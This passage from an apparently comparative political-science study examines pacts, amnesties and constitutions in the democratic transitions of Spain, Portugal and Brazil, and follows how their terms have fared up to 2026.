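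The amnesty law passed on 14 October 1977 by 296 votes to 2, with 18 abstentions and one void vote (Congreso de los Diputados 1977). Every large group except Alianza Popular had sponsored it. Antonio Carro, a former minister of Franco, said the party would abstain because repeated amnesties weakened respect for the law, but he offered to drop these doubts if the house promised that this amnesty would be the last. Marcelino Camacho, a Communist deputy and union leader who had spent years in Franco's prisons, defended the amnesty as an act of national reconciliation. Very few people on the left were then asking for trials.

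### The Moncloa Pacts

Prices were rising by about 26 per cent a year. If unions demanded pay rises to match, inflation would continue at that rate or climb. The pacts therefore based wages on expected rather than past inflation. The government aimed to keep average inflation in 1978 to 22 per cent, and each company could raise its total wage bill by 20 per cent, or 22 per cent including promotions and seniority. Companies that exceeded the limit would lose tax and credit benefits, and those that did so because of union demands could also dismiss up to 5 per cent of their staff. Wages could be revised if prices rose by more than 11.5 per cent in the first half of the year.

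In return, the left mainly gained reforms. The signatories promised a single progressive income tax, a permanent wealth tax, more money for unemployment insurance and a programme of school building. A second agreement dealt with law and politics. Under it, detainees would have a lawyer from the moment of arrest, ordinary courts would try police officers for their conduct in keeping public order, and only judges could ban a party. Adultery and the sale of contraceptives would no longer be crimes. The Presidencia del Gobierno's *Los Pactos de la Moncloa* (1977) prints the texts of both agreements.

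Popular accounts disagree about who signed and when. Some say that the unions signed on 25 October and that Congress approved the pacts on 17 October, which would have been eight days before the signing. The primary record is the Boletín Oficial de las Cortes' *Acuerdo sobre Medidas Económicas* (1977). It shows that ten politicians signed the economic agreement on 25 October 1977:

- Suárez, as prime minister, and Leopoldo Calvo-Sotelo for the UCD
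- Felipe González, Joan Reventós, Josep Maria Triginer and Enrique Tierno Galván, from four Socialist parties or federations
- Santiago Carrillo for the Communists
- Manuel Fraga for Alianza Popular
- Juan Ajuriaguerra for the Basque nationalists and Miquel Roca for the Catalan nationalists

No union or employers' association is on the list. Lázaro Vicente writes in *Los pactos que nos llevan a Europa* (2016) that they ratified the pacts later. The political agreement is dated 27 October, and Alianza Popular did not join it. Congress endorsed the economic agreement the same day. De la Cuadra reported in *La izquierda y la derecha se definen ante el pacto económico* that the session was a round of statements without a debate. The Senate endorsed both agreements on 11 November.

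Inflation fell to about 16 per cent by the end of 1978 and averaged less than the 22 per cent target for the year. The wage limit probably helped, but so did tight control of the money supply, and the two effects are hard to separate. Parliament passed the new income tax in 1978. Other promised reforms were delayed or weakened, unemployment passed 20 per cent in the mid-1980s, and strikes were more extensive in 1979 than in 1976. The people who made the largest immediate sacrifice took no part in the negotiations, and their leaders could not always make them keep to the agreement. O'Donnell and Schmitter had this weakness in mind when they called economic pacts the hardest to carry out.

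### The constitution of 1978

Seven deputies wrote the first draft of the constitution: Gabriel Cisneros, Miguel Herrero de Miñón and José Pedro Pérez-Llorca of the UCD, the Socialist Gregorio Peces-Barba, the Communist Jordi Solé Tura, Fraga, and Roca for the Catalan nationalists. The Basque nationalists had no drafter. The seven met in private, and Peces-Barba walked out in March 1978, complaining that the UCD and the right were voting together to override earlier compromises. On the night of 22 May, UCD and Socialist negotiators settled about 25 disputed articles over dinner at a Madrid restaurant. The committee then approved them with little argument, and deputies from the smaller parties complained that the public debate had become a formality.

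Where the negotiators could not agree, they often chose words that each side could read in its own way. Article 2 proclaims the "indissoluble unity" of the Spanish nation and also guarantees autonomy to its "nationalities and regions", without naming them or explaining the difference between the two. The constitution does not fix the number of self-governing regions or give them all the same powers. It grants "everyone" the right to life without saying whether this includes the unborn, which left abortion to later parliaments and judges. There is no state religion, but the state must cooperate with the Catholic Church. In the broader compromise, the left accepted the monarchy and a market economy, while the right accepted a king without governing power, regional self-government and strong union rights.

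About 88 per cent of voters approved the constitution on 6 December 1978. Abstention rose from 22.28 per cent in the first referendum to 32.3 per cent. A newspaper comparison, *La diferencia de abstenciones define el desencanto de la derecha* (1978), attributed the rise to disenchantment on the right. That can be only part of the explanation, because the main Basque nationalist party also called for abstention, and more than half of Basque voters abstained.

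### How the terms have fared

On 23 February 1981 about 200 civil guards under Lieutenant-Colonel Antonio Tejero seized Congress and held the deputies overnight. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets. In the early hours of 24 February the King appeared on television in uniform and ordered the army to obey the constitution, and the coup collapsed later that day. Courts later sentenced its leaders to thirty years in prison. The pacts had not satisfied everyone in the army, whose officers had signed none of them and were angry about Basque terrorism and regional autonomy. Less than two years after the coup attempt, the Socialists won an election and took office without military resistance. Many scholars date the consolidation of Spanish democracy from that point.

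The constitution's vague wording on the regions made agreement possible in 1978 but postponed the conflict. Seventeen autonomous communities now run most schools and hospitals. The Basque armed group ETA killed most of its victims after Franco's death and continued killing until 2010. The Constitutional Court cut back Catalonia's new statute of autonomy in 2010, and in 2017 the Catalan government held an independence referendum that the court had banned. In 2024, parliament granted an amnesty to people involved in the independence campaign. The law's preamble in BOE (2024) cites the 1977 amnesty law as its most important precedent. The Constitutional Court upheld most of the 2024 amnesty in June 2025.

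Parliament amended the constitution only three times between 1978 and 2024. It let citizens of other European countries stand in local elections (1992), limited public deficits (2011), and modernized the article on disability (2024). Changing the monarchy or the constitution's basic principles requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers, an election, a two-thirds vote in both new chambers, and a referendum.

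The amnesty has been the most disputed term. A 2007 law recognized victims of the Civil War and the dictatorship, gave them some compensation, and declared the verdicts of Franco's political courts illegitimate. In 2008 the judge Baltasar Garzón opened an inquiry into more than 114,000 disappearances. In 2012 the Supreme Court acquitted him of abusing judicial office, but held that the amnesty and the passage of time ruled out prosecutions. Victims turned to Argentina, where a judge sought the arrest of about twenty former officials, but Spain refused to extradite them.

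A second memory law, in 2022, annulled the political verdicts, created a special prosecutor and required judges to interpret the amnesty in line with international law, under which states may not pardon torture or crimes against humanity. The law has changed less than its supporters hoped. In 2024 the Constitutional Court rejected a torture victim's appeal, partly because Spanish law had no offence of crimes against humanity when the acts took place. In 2025, fifty years after Franco's death, prosecutors in Barcelona took testimony about torture at the city's police headquarters. The amnesty is still in force in 2026, and its guarantee to the old rulers has held almost completely. Most of them have died, and no Spanish court has convicted an official of the dictatorship of crimes against humanity.

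### What one case can establish

The Spanish case disproves some universal claims about transitions. It shows that a pact can include the Communists, that legalizing them need not bring down the transition, and that a negotiated democracy can let its main opposition govern within a few years. The order of events also counts against one common reading of the case, because Spain held its founding election before the major pacts. Its leaders therefore knew how much support each of them had when they negotiated, and voters had elected most of the negotiators.

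Spain's case alone cannot show that the pacts caused the transition to succeed. Spain also had a fairly wealthy economy, a king whom the army obeyed, an evenly divided electorate, fresh memories of where polarization had led, and the hope of joining the European Community, which it did in 1986. With one country and so many favourable conditions, nobody can tell which were necessary. Portugal also became a stable democracy in the same period, but after a rupture with the old regime.

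Edles also asks why such settlements are so rare if compromise was simply the rational choice. Theorists often reply that the Civil War had taught Spaniards moderation, but people can equally come out of a civil war fearing and hating the other side. Edles thinks that Spaniards came to see democracy as the goal and violence as an unacceptable means, and that theories of self-interest cannot explain why. This is plausible, but no easier to test on a single country. The near tie of 1977 is a more promising explanation because it can be tested elsewhere. If Sánchez-Cuenca is right, broad pacts should be less common where one side wins the first election easily.

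## Portugal, 1974 to the present

Portugal became a democracy without a bargain between the old rulers and their opponents like the one Spain is known for. The coup of April 1974 sent the dictatorship's leaders into exile without any guarantees. The officers behind the coup made pacts with the new political parties, but those pacts gave guarantees to the revolutionaries.

### From coup to revolution

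By 1974 Portugal had been fighting independence movements in Africa for thirteen years. The captains and majors who bore much of the burden first organized over a professional grievance. Rezola (2012), in *O Movimento das Forças Armadas e a Assembleia Constituinte na Revolução Portuguesa*, shows that by the time of the coup their group, the Armed Forces Movement (MFA), had a political programme. In it, the officers promised to hold free elections within a year for an assembly that would write a constitution. They gave the MFA no place in the new institutions because they meant to hand over power.

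On 25 April 1974 the MFA asked people by radio to stay at home. Thousands came out anyway, put carnations in the soldiers' rifles and surrounded the barracks where Prime Minister Marcelo Caetano had taken refuge. Caetano surrendered to General António de Spínola, a conservative critic of the war, who became president. Spínola had insisted on excluding some political prisoners from the amnesty, but with crowds waiting outside the prisons, the new authorities released them all within two days.

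Over the following months, discipline in the army broke down and governments lost much of their power to enforce decisions. Fishman (2023), in *Portugal before and after democracy*, calls this a "state crisis", a term from Theda Skocpol's theory of revolutions. People could now do things the police would normally have stopped. Committees in ministries, schools, newspapers and companies drove out colleagues linked to the dictatorship, and by February 1975 about 12,000 people had lost their posts or were suspended. Workers occupied factories, and in the south farm labourers eventually took over more than a million hectares. The Communist Party grew from at most 6,000 members at the time of the coup to about 30,000 by October, according to Sousa (2019) in *Os Pactos MFA-Partidos e as origens do sistema de governo*.

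In July 1974 Spínola's allies tried to slow the process by proposing to elect a president first and put off the constituent assembly until late 1976, but the MFA refused. Spínola resigned in September. On 11 March 1975 officers loyal to him attempted a coup, and when it failed he fled to Spain. Theorists had feared that mobilization would provoke a coup from the right, but in Portugal the attempted coup greatly strengthened the radicals. Within days the MFA had set up a Council of the Revolution with sweeping powers, and the government had nationalized the banks and insurance companies. Electricity, steel, cement and much of transport followed.

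### The first pact and the election of April 1975

The Communists and parts of the far left had wanted to delay the election, arguing that 48 years of dictatorship had left voters unprepared. Others wanted the MFA to appoint 10 to 20 per cent of the assembly. In November 1974 the Communist leader, Álvaro Cunhal, suggested instead that the parties and the officers agree on the outline of the constitution in advance.

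The main parties signed an agreement with the military officers on 11 April 1975, two weeks before the election. The Council of the Revolution would remain in place for a transitional period and would have to ratify the constitution. An electoral college that included an assembly of officers would choose the president. No party yet knew how many votes it had, and a common view is that some party leaders signed only because they feared that the officers would otherwise cancel the election.

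Turnout on 25 April 1975 was 91.7 per cent.

| Party | Position | Vote (%) | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist Party (PS) | Centre-left | 37.9 | 116 |
| Popular Democratic Party (PPD) | Centre-right | 26.4 | 81 |
| Communist Party (PCP) | Communist | 12.5 | 30 |
| Democratic and Social Centre (CDS) | Christian democratic | 7.6 | 16 |
| Portuguese Democratic Movement (MDP/CDE) | Allied with the Communists | 4.1 | 5 |
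| Popular Democratic Union (UDP) | Far left | 0.8 | 1 |

The remaining seat went to the deputy for Macau. Some officers had encouraged undecided voters to cast a blank ballot as a sign of trust in the MFA, but only about 7 per cent of ballots were blank or spoiled. The Socialists and the PPD together held nearly four-fifths of the seats.

The officers could claim authority because they had overthrown the dictatorship, and the occupiers because they spoke for the poor. Neither group could show how many people agreed with it, as the Socialists now could. In July an MFA assembly approved a plan for a pyramid of local committees, chosen by show of hands, with a national assembly four or five steps removed from the voters. The April pact had been intended to restrain the deputies, but the Socialist deputy Mário Sottomayor Cardia now used it to defend them, answering that the plan broke its provision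 for a parliament elected by direct and secret ballot.

The Socialists relied on street mobilization as well as votes, filling squares with their supporters, while in the north crowds attacked Communist offices. In August nine leading officers, including Ernesto Melo Antunes, called for a gradual path to socialism through political democracy. Rezola considers their informal alliance with the Socialists fundamental to what followed, because it combined an electoral mandate with some of the revolution's authority. In September the MFA removed the prime minister, Vasco Gonçalves, who was close to the Communists. But on 12 November striking construction workers besieged parliament and held the deputies for 36 hours, and politicians and officers discussed moving the assembly to Porto.

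The final clash concerned an army command. According to the public broadcaster RTP, the Council decided on 20 November to give the Lisbon military region to Vasco Lourenço, one of the nine, although several units had opposed the removal of the radical Otelo Saraiva de Carvalho. On 25 November paratroopers seized air bases, and forces under António Ramalho Eanes defeated them. Historians still dispute the Communist Party's role. The winners did not ban the party, and Melo Antunes said on television on 26 November that the country still needed it. This restraint probably helped the settlement as much as the military victory did, because it gave the losers a reason to stay within the rules. These events also support Bermeo's point that democracy can survive continuing unrest if the extremists look likely to lose elections.

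### The second pact and the constitution

After 25 November the parties demanded a new agreement, and they signed it with the MFA on 26 February 1976. It provided for direct election of the president and abolished the officers' assembly. It kept the Council of the Revolution, which could advise the president, rule on whether laws were constitutional and legislate for the armed forces. CVCE's *Programa do Governo Constitucional* (1976) shows that the first elected government accepted the Council's power to legislate for the armed forces as part of the constitutional order.

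Sousa concludes that the MFA was the principal author of the constitution's system of government. This is convincing for the Council, but less so for the directly elected presidency, which the largest parties also wanted. How the two pacts differ is more informative than who wrote them. In the ten months between them, an election and a failed uprising shifted power towards the parties, and the terms changed accordingly.

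The economic clauses were radical. Article 10, in the original text kept by the Marxists Internet Archive, required the "collective appropriation of the main means of production", and another article made the nationalizations irreversible. Most parties then called themselves socialist in some sense, so the officers did not simply impose these clauses. When the assembly approved the constitution on 2 April 1976, only the 15 CDS deputies present voted against it. In the election three weeks later, the CDS doubled its share of the vote to 16 per cent, and the Socialists went on to form a minority government. Eanes won the presidency in June.

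The officers' guarantee lasted about six years. In 1982 the Socialists and the centre-right supplied the two-thirds majority needed to abolish the Council, and they divided its powers among other bodies, including a new Constitutional Court. The army did not resist. Both sides had always treated the Council as transitional, and because the officers had overthrown the dictatorship, they had less to fear from elected governments than a dictatorship's loyal officers would have had.

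The economic terms were harder to remove because the constitution listed collective ownership among its "material limits", the principles that no revision may change. In 1989 the Socialists and the PPD, by then renamed the Social Democratic Party (PSD), amended the list, much as Suárez's allies had got around Franco's permanent principles, and privatization followed. Governments had been returning occupied land since 1977, and most victims of the purges had recovered their posts by the mid-1980s. The most radical terms of the rupture therefore did not last as long as Spain's negotiated amnesty. Constitutional revision requires no referendum, which helped parliament revise the constitution seven times between 1982 and 2005.

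### What the comparison with Spain can show

Portugal and Spain are useful to compare because they were Catholic neighbours with long right-wing dictatorships, became democracies within a few years of each other and joined the European Community on the same day. Their different transitions are therefore a plausible explanation for any later differences between them.

Fishman (2019), in *Democratic Practice*, makes the fullest case that the way Portugal and Spain became democracies still shapes how their politicians treat protest. In Portugal, the revolution briefly overturned hierarchies in the state, schools, newsrooms and firms. Politicians who learned politics in those years came to treat demonstrators, including poor ones, as legitimate participants in decisions. In Spain, leaders who feared a military backlash kept protest apart from institutions, and Fishman argues that this habit survived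 too. Because his claim concerns unwritten understandings of democracy, it can hold even though the Portuguese constitution's socialist clauses are gone.

Fishman's best example is from September 2012, when a centre-right government under an international bailout proposed to raise workers' social security contributions and cut employers'. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated, and the government dropped the plan within days. Spain's government mostly avoided engaging with protesters in those years and increased the penalties for some forms of protest. Fishman also points to Portugal's participatory budgets, in which residents propose and vote on public spending. Right-wing councils often continued them, and the national government adopted one in 2017. Other indicators are fairer news coverage of protest, higher employment among women, lower unemployment, and the best results in southern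 Europe on several measures in the 2018 PISA school tests.

Tiago Fernandes (2015), in *Revolução, reforma e democracia*, argues that Portugal's revolution left popular associations in a stronger position than Spain's reform did. Fernandes and Rui Branco also argue, in *Revolutionary Coalitions*, that an inclusive democracy is more likely when the revolutionary coalition brings together many subordinate classes and political and military groups. This helps to explain why other revolutions have ended in dictatorship, and it means that rupture alone does not explain Portugal's outcome. A stronger legal position does not guarantee wide participation either, and Fishman lists civic involvement among the areas where Portugal still has difficulties.

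Wealth is the easiest rival explanation to assess. In the mid-1970s Portugal was poorer, less industrialized and more unequal than Spain, and a significant minority of its people could not read, so greater wealth cannot explain why it became more inclusive. Its low starting point can explain some of its rapid progress, however, because it had more room to catch up. In a review of *Democratic Practice*, Paris (2020) notes that Portugal still has low wages and high income inequality by European standards, that the two countries' welfare states are more alike than different, and that Spain has moved faster in electing women to parliament.

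Regional conflict is a more serious rival explanation. Mainland Portugal has no equivalent of the Basque or Catalan conflicts, and a Spanish government facing terrorism or a campaign for independence has reasons to distrust protest that are unrelated to how Franco's regime ended. Fishman replies that closed political habits made the Catalan crisis worse, because Madrid would not negotiate with moderate Catalans. That may be true of the years after 2010. But Catalan and Basque nationalism are much older than the transition and could have caused both the caution of the 1970s and the habits that Fishman observes later, a possibility that a comparison of only two countries cannot rule out.

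Economic policy is partly a rival explanation to Fishman's and partly a step in his own argument. In the 1970s Portuguese policymakers, under pressure from below and advised by Keynesian economists from the United States, gave priority to employment, while Spain's gave priority to reducing inflation, as in the Moncloa Pacts. By the mid-1990s Spain's unemployment rate was more than three times Portugal's. This supports Fishman if the revolution caused the choice of policy. But wages, the exchange rate and employment contracts also differed over the next twenty years, and not all of those differences can easily be traced to 1974. The figures on women's work are also hard to attribute to the revolution. Fishman says that women's participation in the workforce was already above the European average in 1974, after the coup, and he takes this as a rapid effect of the revolution. A change of that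 size in a few months would be remarkable, and conscription and emigration had been taking men out of the workforce for over a decade.

Timing also makes it hard to attribute the differences between Portugal and Spain to their transitions. In Fishman's account, stable differences appear only in the 1990s, after two later developments. In Spain, the moderate UCD collapsed in 1982 and a party further to the right replaced it. In Portugal, social spending grew rapidly following the privatizations after 1989. Both developments may be legacies of the transitions, but each could have turned out differently.

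The narrower claim, that Portuguese politics is more open to protest, has the best support. Paris reports that later research confirms it, but doubts that protest did much to reverse austerity as a whole. The Constitutional Court, which struck down several cuts, may have mattered more. If so, part of the revolution's legacy reached citizens through the social rights in the 1976 constitution, which leaves less to explain by political culture.

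### Chega and the constitution in 2026

Fishman also cited the stability of Portugal's parties during the financial crisis as a benefit of the country's inclusive politics. That stability has since ended. Chega, a radical right party that André Ventura founded in 2019, won one seat that year. In May 2025 it won 22.8 per cent of the vote and 60 of the 230 seats, more seats than the Socialists. Vox, its Spanish counterpart, won about 12 per cent of the vote in Spain's 2023 election. Openness to protest from the left has evidently not protected Portugal from the rise of the radical right, though Fishman's theory did not strictly require it to.

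The 2025 election also changed which parties can revise the constitution, which requires 154 votes in parliament. The governing centre-right alliance, Chega and the small Liberal Initiative have 160 seats between them, so for the first time the right can revise it without the Socialists. The governing alliance and the Socialists together have only 149.

Chega filed a constitutional revision bill in May 2026. According to Jornal Económico's *Chega faz aditamento ao seu projeto de revisão constitucional* (2026), the speaker sent it for legal review because it might breach the constitution's material limits, and the left protested that he could only admit or reject it. RTP's *Montenegro nega negociações com o Chega para revisão constitucional* (2026) reported that in July the prime minister, Luís Montenegro of the PSD, denied negotiating with Chega and put the subject off until 2027. The Socialists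 then made respect for the limits a condition of letting the 2027 budget pass, and the PSD agreed, though it wanted a revision "without taboos" (Executive Digest, *PSD promete manter limites materiais da Constituição*, 2026). Carrapatoso (2026), in *O caminho (imprevisível) para a revisão constitucional*, points out that the PSD could still pass particular changes with Chega and the Liberals against the Socialists' wishes.

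Ventura wants parliament to approve the revision on 25 November 2027, the anniversary of the radicals' defeat, as Lourinho (2026) reports in *André Ventura desafia PSD e quer aprovar revisão constitucional*. Chega says the PSD has agreed to begin the process in January. The constitution's material limits on revision still cover proportional representation and the rights of workers and unions, but the 1989 revision set a precedent for amending the limits themselves.

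## Brazil, 1974 to the present

Brazil's generals took eleven years to leave office. General Ernesto Geisel began to relax the dictatorship when he became president in 1974, a civilian took over in March 1985, and voters did not choose a president directly until late 1989. For most of that time the generals could change the electoral rules whenever a vote went against them, and they repeatedly did.

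### Geisel's opening and its changing rules

The military had seized power in 1964, but it kept Congress open for most of the period and held legislative elections between its own party, ARENA, and an official opposition, the Brazilian Democratic Movement (MDB). Hagopian writes in *Brazil's Transition* that Geisel expected to win freer elections. The economy had boomed for seven years, and the MDB was so weak in 1972 that it considered disbanding. Softliners also feared that the armed forces would lose civilian support unless somebody restrained the security services.

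A CIA memorandum of April 1974 reported that Geisel had agreed to continue the summary execution of "dangerous subversives", but he also wanted control over the interrogators. In October 1975, interrogators at an army centre in São Paulo tortured the journalist Vladimir Herzog to death, and a metalworker died there three months later. Geisel dismissed the regional commander, and in 1977 he dismissed his hardline army minister.

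The elections were harder to control. In 1974 the MDB won 16 of the 22 Senate seats at stake and raised its share of the lower house from 28 to 44 per cent. That was enough to block constitutional amendments, and in March 1977 it blocked a reform of the courts. Geisel closed Congress for two weeks and changed the constitution by decree. His "April Package" had five main parts:

- State electoral colleges, which ARENA mostly controlled, would go on choosing the governors.
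- The same colleges would choose a third of the Senate. Brazilians called these members "bionic senators".
- Less populated states, where ARENA was strong, gained seats in the lower house.
- An absolute majority in Congress, no longer two-thirds, could amend the constitution.
- The next president would serve six years instead of five.

In 1978 the MDB won more votes for the Senate than ARENA did, but ARENA kept its majority in both houses.

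With only two parties, every election had become a referendum on the regime. In 1979 the government therefore dissolved both and allowed new ones, expecting the opposition to split. It split into five parties, including the Workers' Party (PT) of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had led large metalworkers' strikes, and a moderate party under Tancredo Neves. ARENA became the Democratic Social Party (PDS). The government's 1981 ban on electoral alliances backfired, leading Neves's party to merge with the MDB's successor, the PMDB. In the 1982 elections the opposition won ten governorships, in states with three-fifths of the electorate, and a slim majority in the lower house.

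The regime's manipulation of elections worked for only one election at a time. Fernando Henrique Cardoso, an opposition politician who later became president, had argued that the opposition should use even rigged elections to lay siege to the regime until people inside it were ready to negotiate. By 1982 that strategy looked sound, though nobody knows whether a boycott would have ended the dictatorship sooner.

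### The amnesty of 1979

Relatives of prisoners, lawyers and the Catholic Church had campaigned for a "broad, general and unrestricted" amnesty. Geisel's successor, General João Figueiredo, offered a narrower one. The law of August 1979 pardoned political crimes committed between 2 September 1961 and 15 August 1979, along with "connected" crimes, which it defined as crimes of any kind that were related to political crimes or had a political motive.

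The 1979 amnesty law did not mention torture, soldiers or police, but the authorities read its amnesty for offences "connected" with political crimes to cover the regime's agents. In ordinary criminal law, offences are connected when, for example, the same people commit them together or one conceals another. A torturer's offence has no such link to the victim's. The law also excluded opponents already convicted of terrorism, robbery, kidnapping or personal attacks, including some whom the regime's agents had tortured.

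The opposition gained from the amnesty law, as exiles came home and many prisoners went free. But the law was much less of a negotiated agreement than Spain's amnesty, which a freely elected parliament had passed almost unanimously. In Brazil, an attempt to widen the amnesty failed in the lower house by 206 votes to 201, after the April Package had redistributed its seats.

### The campaign for direct elections

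An electoral college was due to choose Figueiredo's successor in January 1985. In 1983 Dante de Oliveira, a PMDB deputy, proposed a constitutional amendment to let voters do it instead, on 15 November 1984. In a Gallup poll that February, 74 per cent of voters favoured a direct election.

The campaign for the amendment, *Diretas Já* ("Direct Elections Now"), was largely the parties' work, as de Paula and Paccelli argue in *Diretas Já* (2025). Early in 1983 the PMDB was already planning local committees, speaking tours and professional publicity, and the new opposition governors later supplied money and logistics. But the parties did not create the discontent. In April 1983 unemployed people looted shops in São Paulo, shouting that they were hungry, after local industry had cut some 47,000 jobs in two months. The PT and its union allies organized a rally in São Paulo that November almost alone,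 while the PMDB hesitated.

About 60,000 people attended the Curitiba rally of 12 January 1984, which Correio Braziliense (2025) describes as the point of no return. Contemporary estimates put the crowds at the largest rallies at about a million in Rio de Janeiro on 10 April and more than a million in São Paulo on 16 April. Those figures are probably too high, since the polling institute Datafolha later estimated the São Paulo crowd at about 400,000.

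Hagopian's statement that the military did not interfere is true of the rallies but not of the vote on 25 April. The government declared a state of emergency in Brasília and banned live broadcasts of the session, which Bresser-Pereira (1984), in *Na véspera da emenda das diretas*, condemned as a return to the old threats against Congress. The amendment needed 320 votes in the lower house and fell 22 short. The totals and PDS figures in the table come from Congresso em Foco's *Diretas já 40 anos de uma derrota legislativa com sabor de vitória*, and the party strengths come from de Paula and Paccelli.

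| | For | Against | Abstained | Absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition parties | 243 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 244 |
| PDS (government) | 55 | 65 | 3 | 112 | 235 |
| Lower house | 298 | 65 | 3 | 113 | 479 |

PDS deputies defeated the amendment more by staying away than by voting no. It also failed because the government, expecting to lose its majority, had changed another rule in June 1982, restoring the two-thirds requirement that Geisel had abolished in 1977. Under Geisel's rule, its 298 votes would easily have been enough in that house.

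### The bargain that elected Neves

The PDS had a majority in the 686-member electoral college, which consisted of both houses of Congress and six delegates from the majority party in each state assembly. Hagopian (2010), in *The traditional political elite and the transition to democracy*, remarks that Neves's victory there would have seemed impossible a few months earlier.

The majority split over the PDS candidate, Paulo Maluf, a former governor of São Paulo whom many in the party detested. José Sarney resigned as party chairman in June 1984, and the dissidents formed the Liberal Front. They agreed to support Neves for president in return for Sarney's place as his running mate and the promise of a share of the ministries. Neves also assured the generals that there would be no "revanchism", their word for prosecutions. Cardoso helped to persuade the PMDB to take part in an election it had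 been denouncing for months. The PT refused to take part, and three of its eight deputies left the party after voting for Neves. On 15 January 1985 Neves beat Maluf by 480 votes to 180.

*Diretas Já* failed in its stated aim, but it probably forced the regime's politicians to concede more to stay in government. De Paula and Paccelli describe three outcomes that people foresaw in 1983: a president from the PDS, a president negotiated between government and opposition through the electoral college, or a break with the regime through direct elections. Brazil got the second, although the campaign had demanded the third. A quarter of the PDS deputies had now voted publicly against their own government, and any politician who expected to face voters again soon, had a reason to desert it. Maluf's unpopularity is a rival explanation for the party's split, and without him the PDS might have held together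 despite the crowds, but the crowds made it riskier to stay loyal to him.

The opposition also made concessions, accepting the amnesty, an indirect election and a vice-president from the old regime. Neves fell ill on the eve of his inauguration and died in April, so the vice-president, Sarney, who had chaired the military's party until the previous June, governed for five years.

### The constituent congress of 1987–88

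In November 1985 Congress amended the constitution to have the next Congress write a new one. Many on the left had wanted a separate assembly that would write the constitution and then dissolve. Instead, 487 deputies and 72 senators wrote it alongside their ordinary business, and 23 of those senators had been elected in 1982, when voters were not choosing a constituent body. The PMDB had a majority, but many politicians had moved to it from the old ruling party. The political scientist David Fleischer counted more than 200 former members of ARENA among the 559.

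The public had more access than in Spain, where seven deputies wrote the first draft in private. A proposal signed by 30,000 voters and sponsored by three organizations could enter as a "popular amendment", and a representative could defend it before the drafting committee. Campaigners delivered 122 petitions with over 12 million signatures, and 83 of the petitions met the requirements. Each voter could sign up to three, so at least 4 million of about 69 million voters took part.

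The constitution of October 1988 made health care a universal right, which became the basis of a free national health service. It cut the working week from 48 to 44 hours, extended maternity leave to 120 days, protected the right to strike, gave rural workers the same labour rights as urban ones, and recognized indigenous peoples' claims to their land. Petitions contributed to these gains, but unions, health professionals and left-wing deputies also pressed for them inside Congress. Petitions had less effect where property owners organized against them. A petition for land reform was among the most widely signed, but a conservative bloc, the *Centrão* ("big centre"), exempted productive land from expropriation.

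The armed forces lobbied as well, and they got most of what they wanted in Article 142. Some early proposals would have limited them to external defence. The final text also charged them with guaranteeing the constitutional powers and, at the request of any of those powers, law and order. It did not specify what they could do if the powers disagreed.

### Old elites and military prerogatives

The new democracy began with many of the dictatorship's politicians still in place. In *The Traditional Political Elite and the Transition to Democracy in Brazil*, Hagopian studied Neves's home state, Minas Gerais, and found that the negotiations let its traditional elite recapture state offices and party organizations, which they used to regain control of patronage. Hagopian warned that this might undermine democratic politics.

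Alfred Stepan raised a similar concern about the officers in *Rethinking Military Politics* (1988). He listed eleven military prerogatives, including seats in the cabinet, control of intelligence and freedom from legislative oversight, and separately assessed how openly officers fought the government's policies. Under Sarney, Brazil's military had extensive prerogatives and little open conflict with the government. Stepan did not take the lack of conflict as a sign of civilian control, because officers had little reason to fight civilians who left their privileges alone.

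Both warnings described the 1980s better than the next two decades. Civilian presidents cut back the military's role in intelligence and nuclear research, and in 1999 Cardoso replaced the three service ministries with one defence ministry led by a civilian. In *Brazil's Transition*, Hagopian concludes that the compromises "did not permanently constrain democracy" and that civilian control was unambiguous. This counts against Karl's fear that pacts freeze democracy, especially because Lula, whose party had rejected the 1985 bargain, won the presidency in 2002.

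But the military could regain its prerogatives. Jair Bolsonaro, a former army captain who openly admired the dictatorship, became president in 2019 and put thousands of military personnel in civilian posts. By then politicians had amended the constitution about a hundred times, but they had kept Article 142.

### The amnesty in court

The Brazilian Bar Association asked the Supreme Court to rule that "connected crimes" in the 1979 amnesty law did not include the crimes of the regime's agents. On 29 April 2010 the court refused, by seven votes to two. The ruling's official summary appears in a later opinion by Justice Dino (*Recurso Extraordinário com Agravo 1.501.674 Pará*). The majority held that judges must read the phrase as people understood it during the "conciliated transition" of 1979, and that only Congress could revise an amnesty. It also held that the 1988 ban on amnesties for torture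 did not apply retroactively. The 1985 amendment that summoned the constituent congress had repeated the amnesty, which in the majority's view made it part of the new order's foundations. The argument from the 1985 amendment is stronger, since "conciliated" overstates how much conciliation took place in 1979.

Seven months later the Inter-American Court of Human Rights reached the opposite conclusion in a case about some 70 people who disappeared when the army crushed a guerrilla movement in the Araguaia region in the 1970s. The court held that Brazil could not use the amnesty to block investigation or punishment. It ruled against Brazil again in 2018, over Herzog's death, and in 2025, over another killing. The two positions can coexist in law, as Abade and Azevedo explain in *Anistia, prescrição e crimes permanentes na ditadura militar brasileira* (2026), because a statute can satisfy the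 national constitution and still breach a treaty. The international ruling does not annul the national one, but it obliges the state to change its conduct.

A national truth commission, which worked from 2012 to 2014, identified 434 people the regime had killed or made to disappear and named 377 officials as responsible. It recommended prosecutions but had no power to bring them.

In December 2024 Justice Flávio Dino found a narrower way to reopen the question of the amnesty. According to PUC-Rio's *Amicus Curiae ARE 1.501.674 PA* (2026), his test case concerns two officers accused of hiding the remains of three Araguaia guerrillas, whom one of the officers allegedly ambushed and killed in 1973. In February 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to settle the issue for all courts, and a year later Dino voted to exclude continuing crimes from the amnesty. He reasoned that hiding a body is a crime that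 continues until the body is found, and that the amnesty covers nothing after 15 August 1979; otherwise, it would have pardoned in advance an agent who moved a corpse in 1984.

Dino's rule would not reopen the killings themselves. Völkerrechtsblog's *Amnesty or Accountability* (2026) criticizes this approach because it would leave the wider conflict with international law unresolved. Abade and Azevedo see the narrowness as an advantage because the court could adopt the rule without reversing its 2010 decision. Justice Alexandre de Moraes asked for more time to study the case, which was still pending in July 2026.

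### The coup trial and the new amnesty dispute

Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election to Lula. His supporters camped outside army barracks, many citing Article 142 as grounds for military intervention. On 8 January 2023 they ransacked Congress, the presidential palace and the Supreme Court. In April 2024 the court ruled unanimously that the article gives the armed forces no authority to arbitrate between the branches of government.

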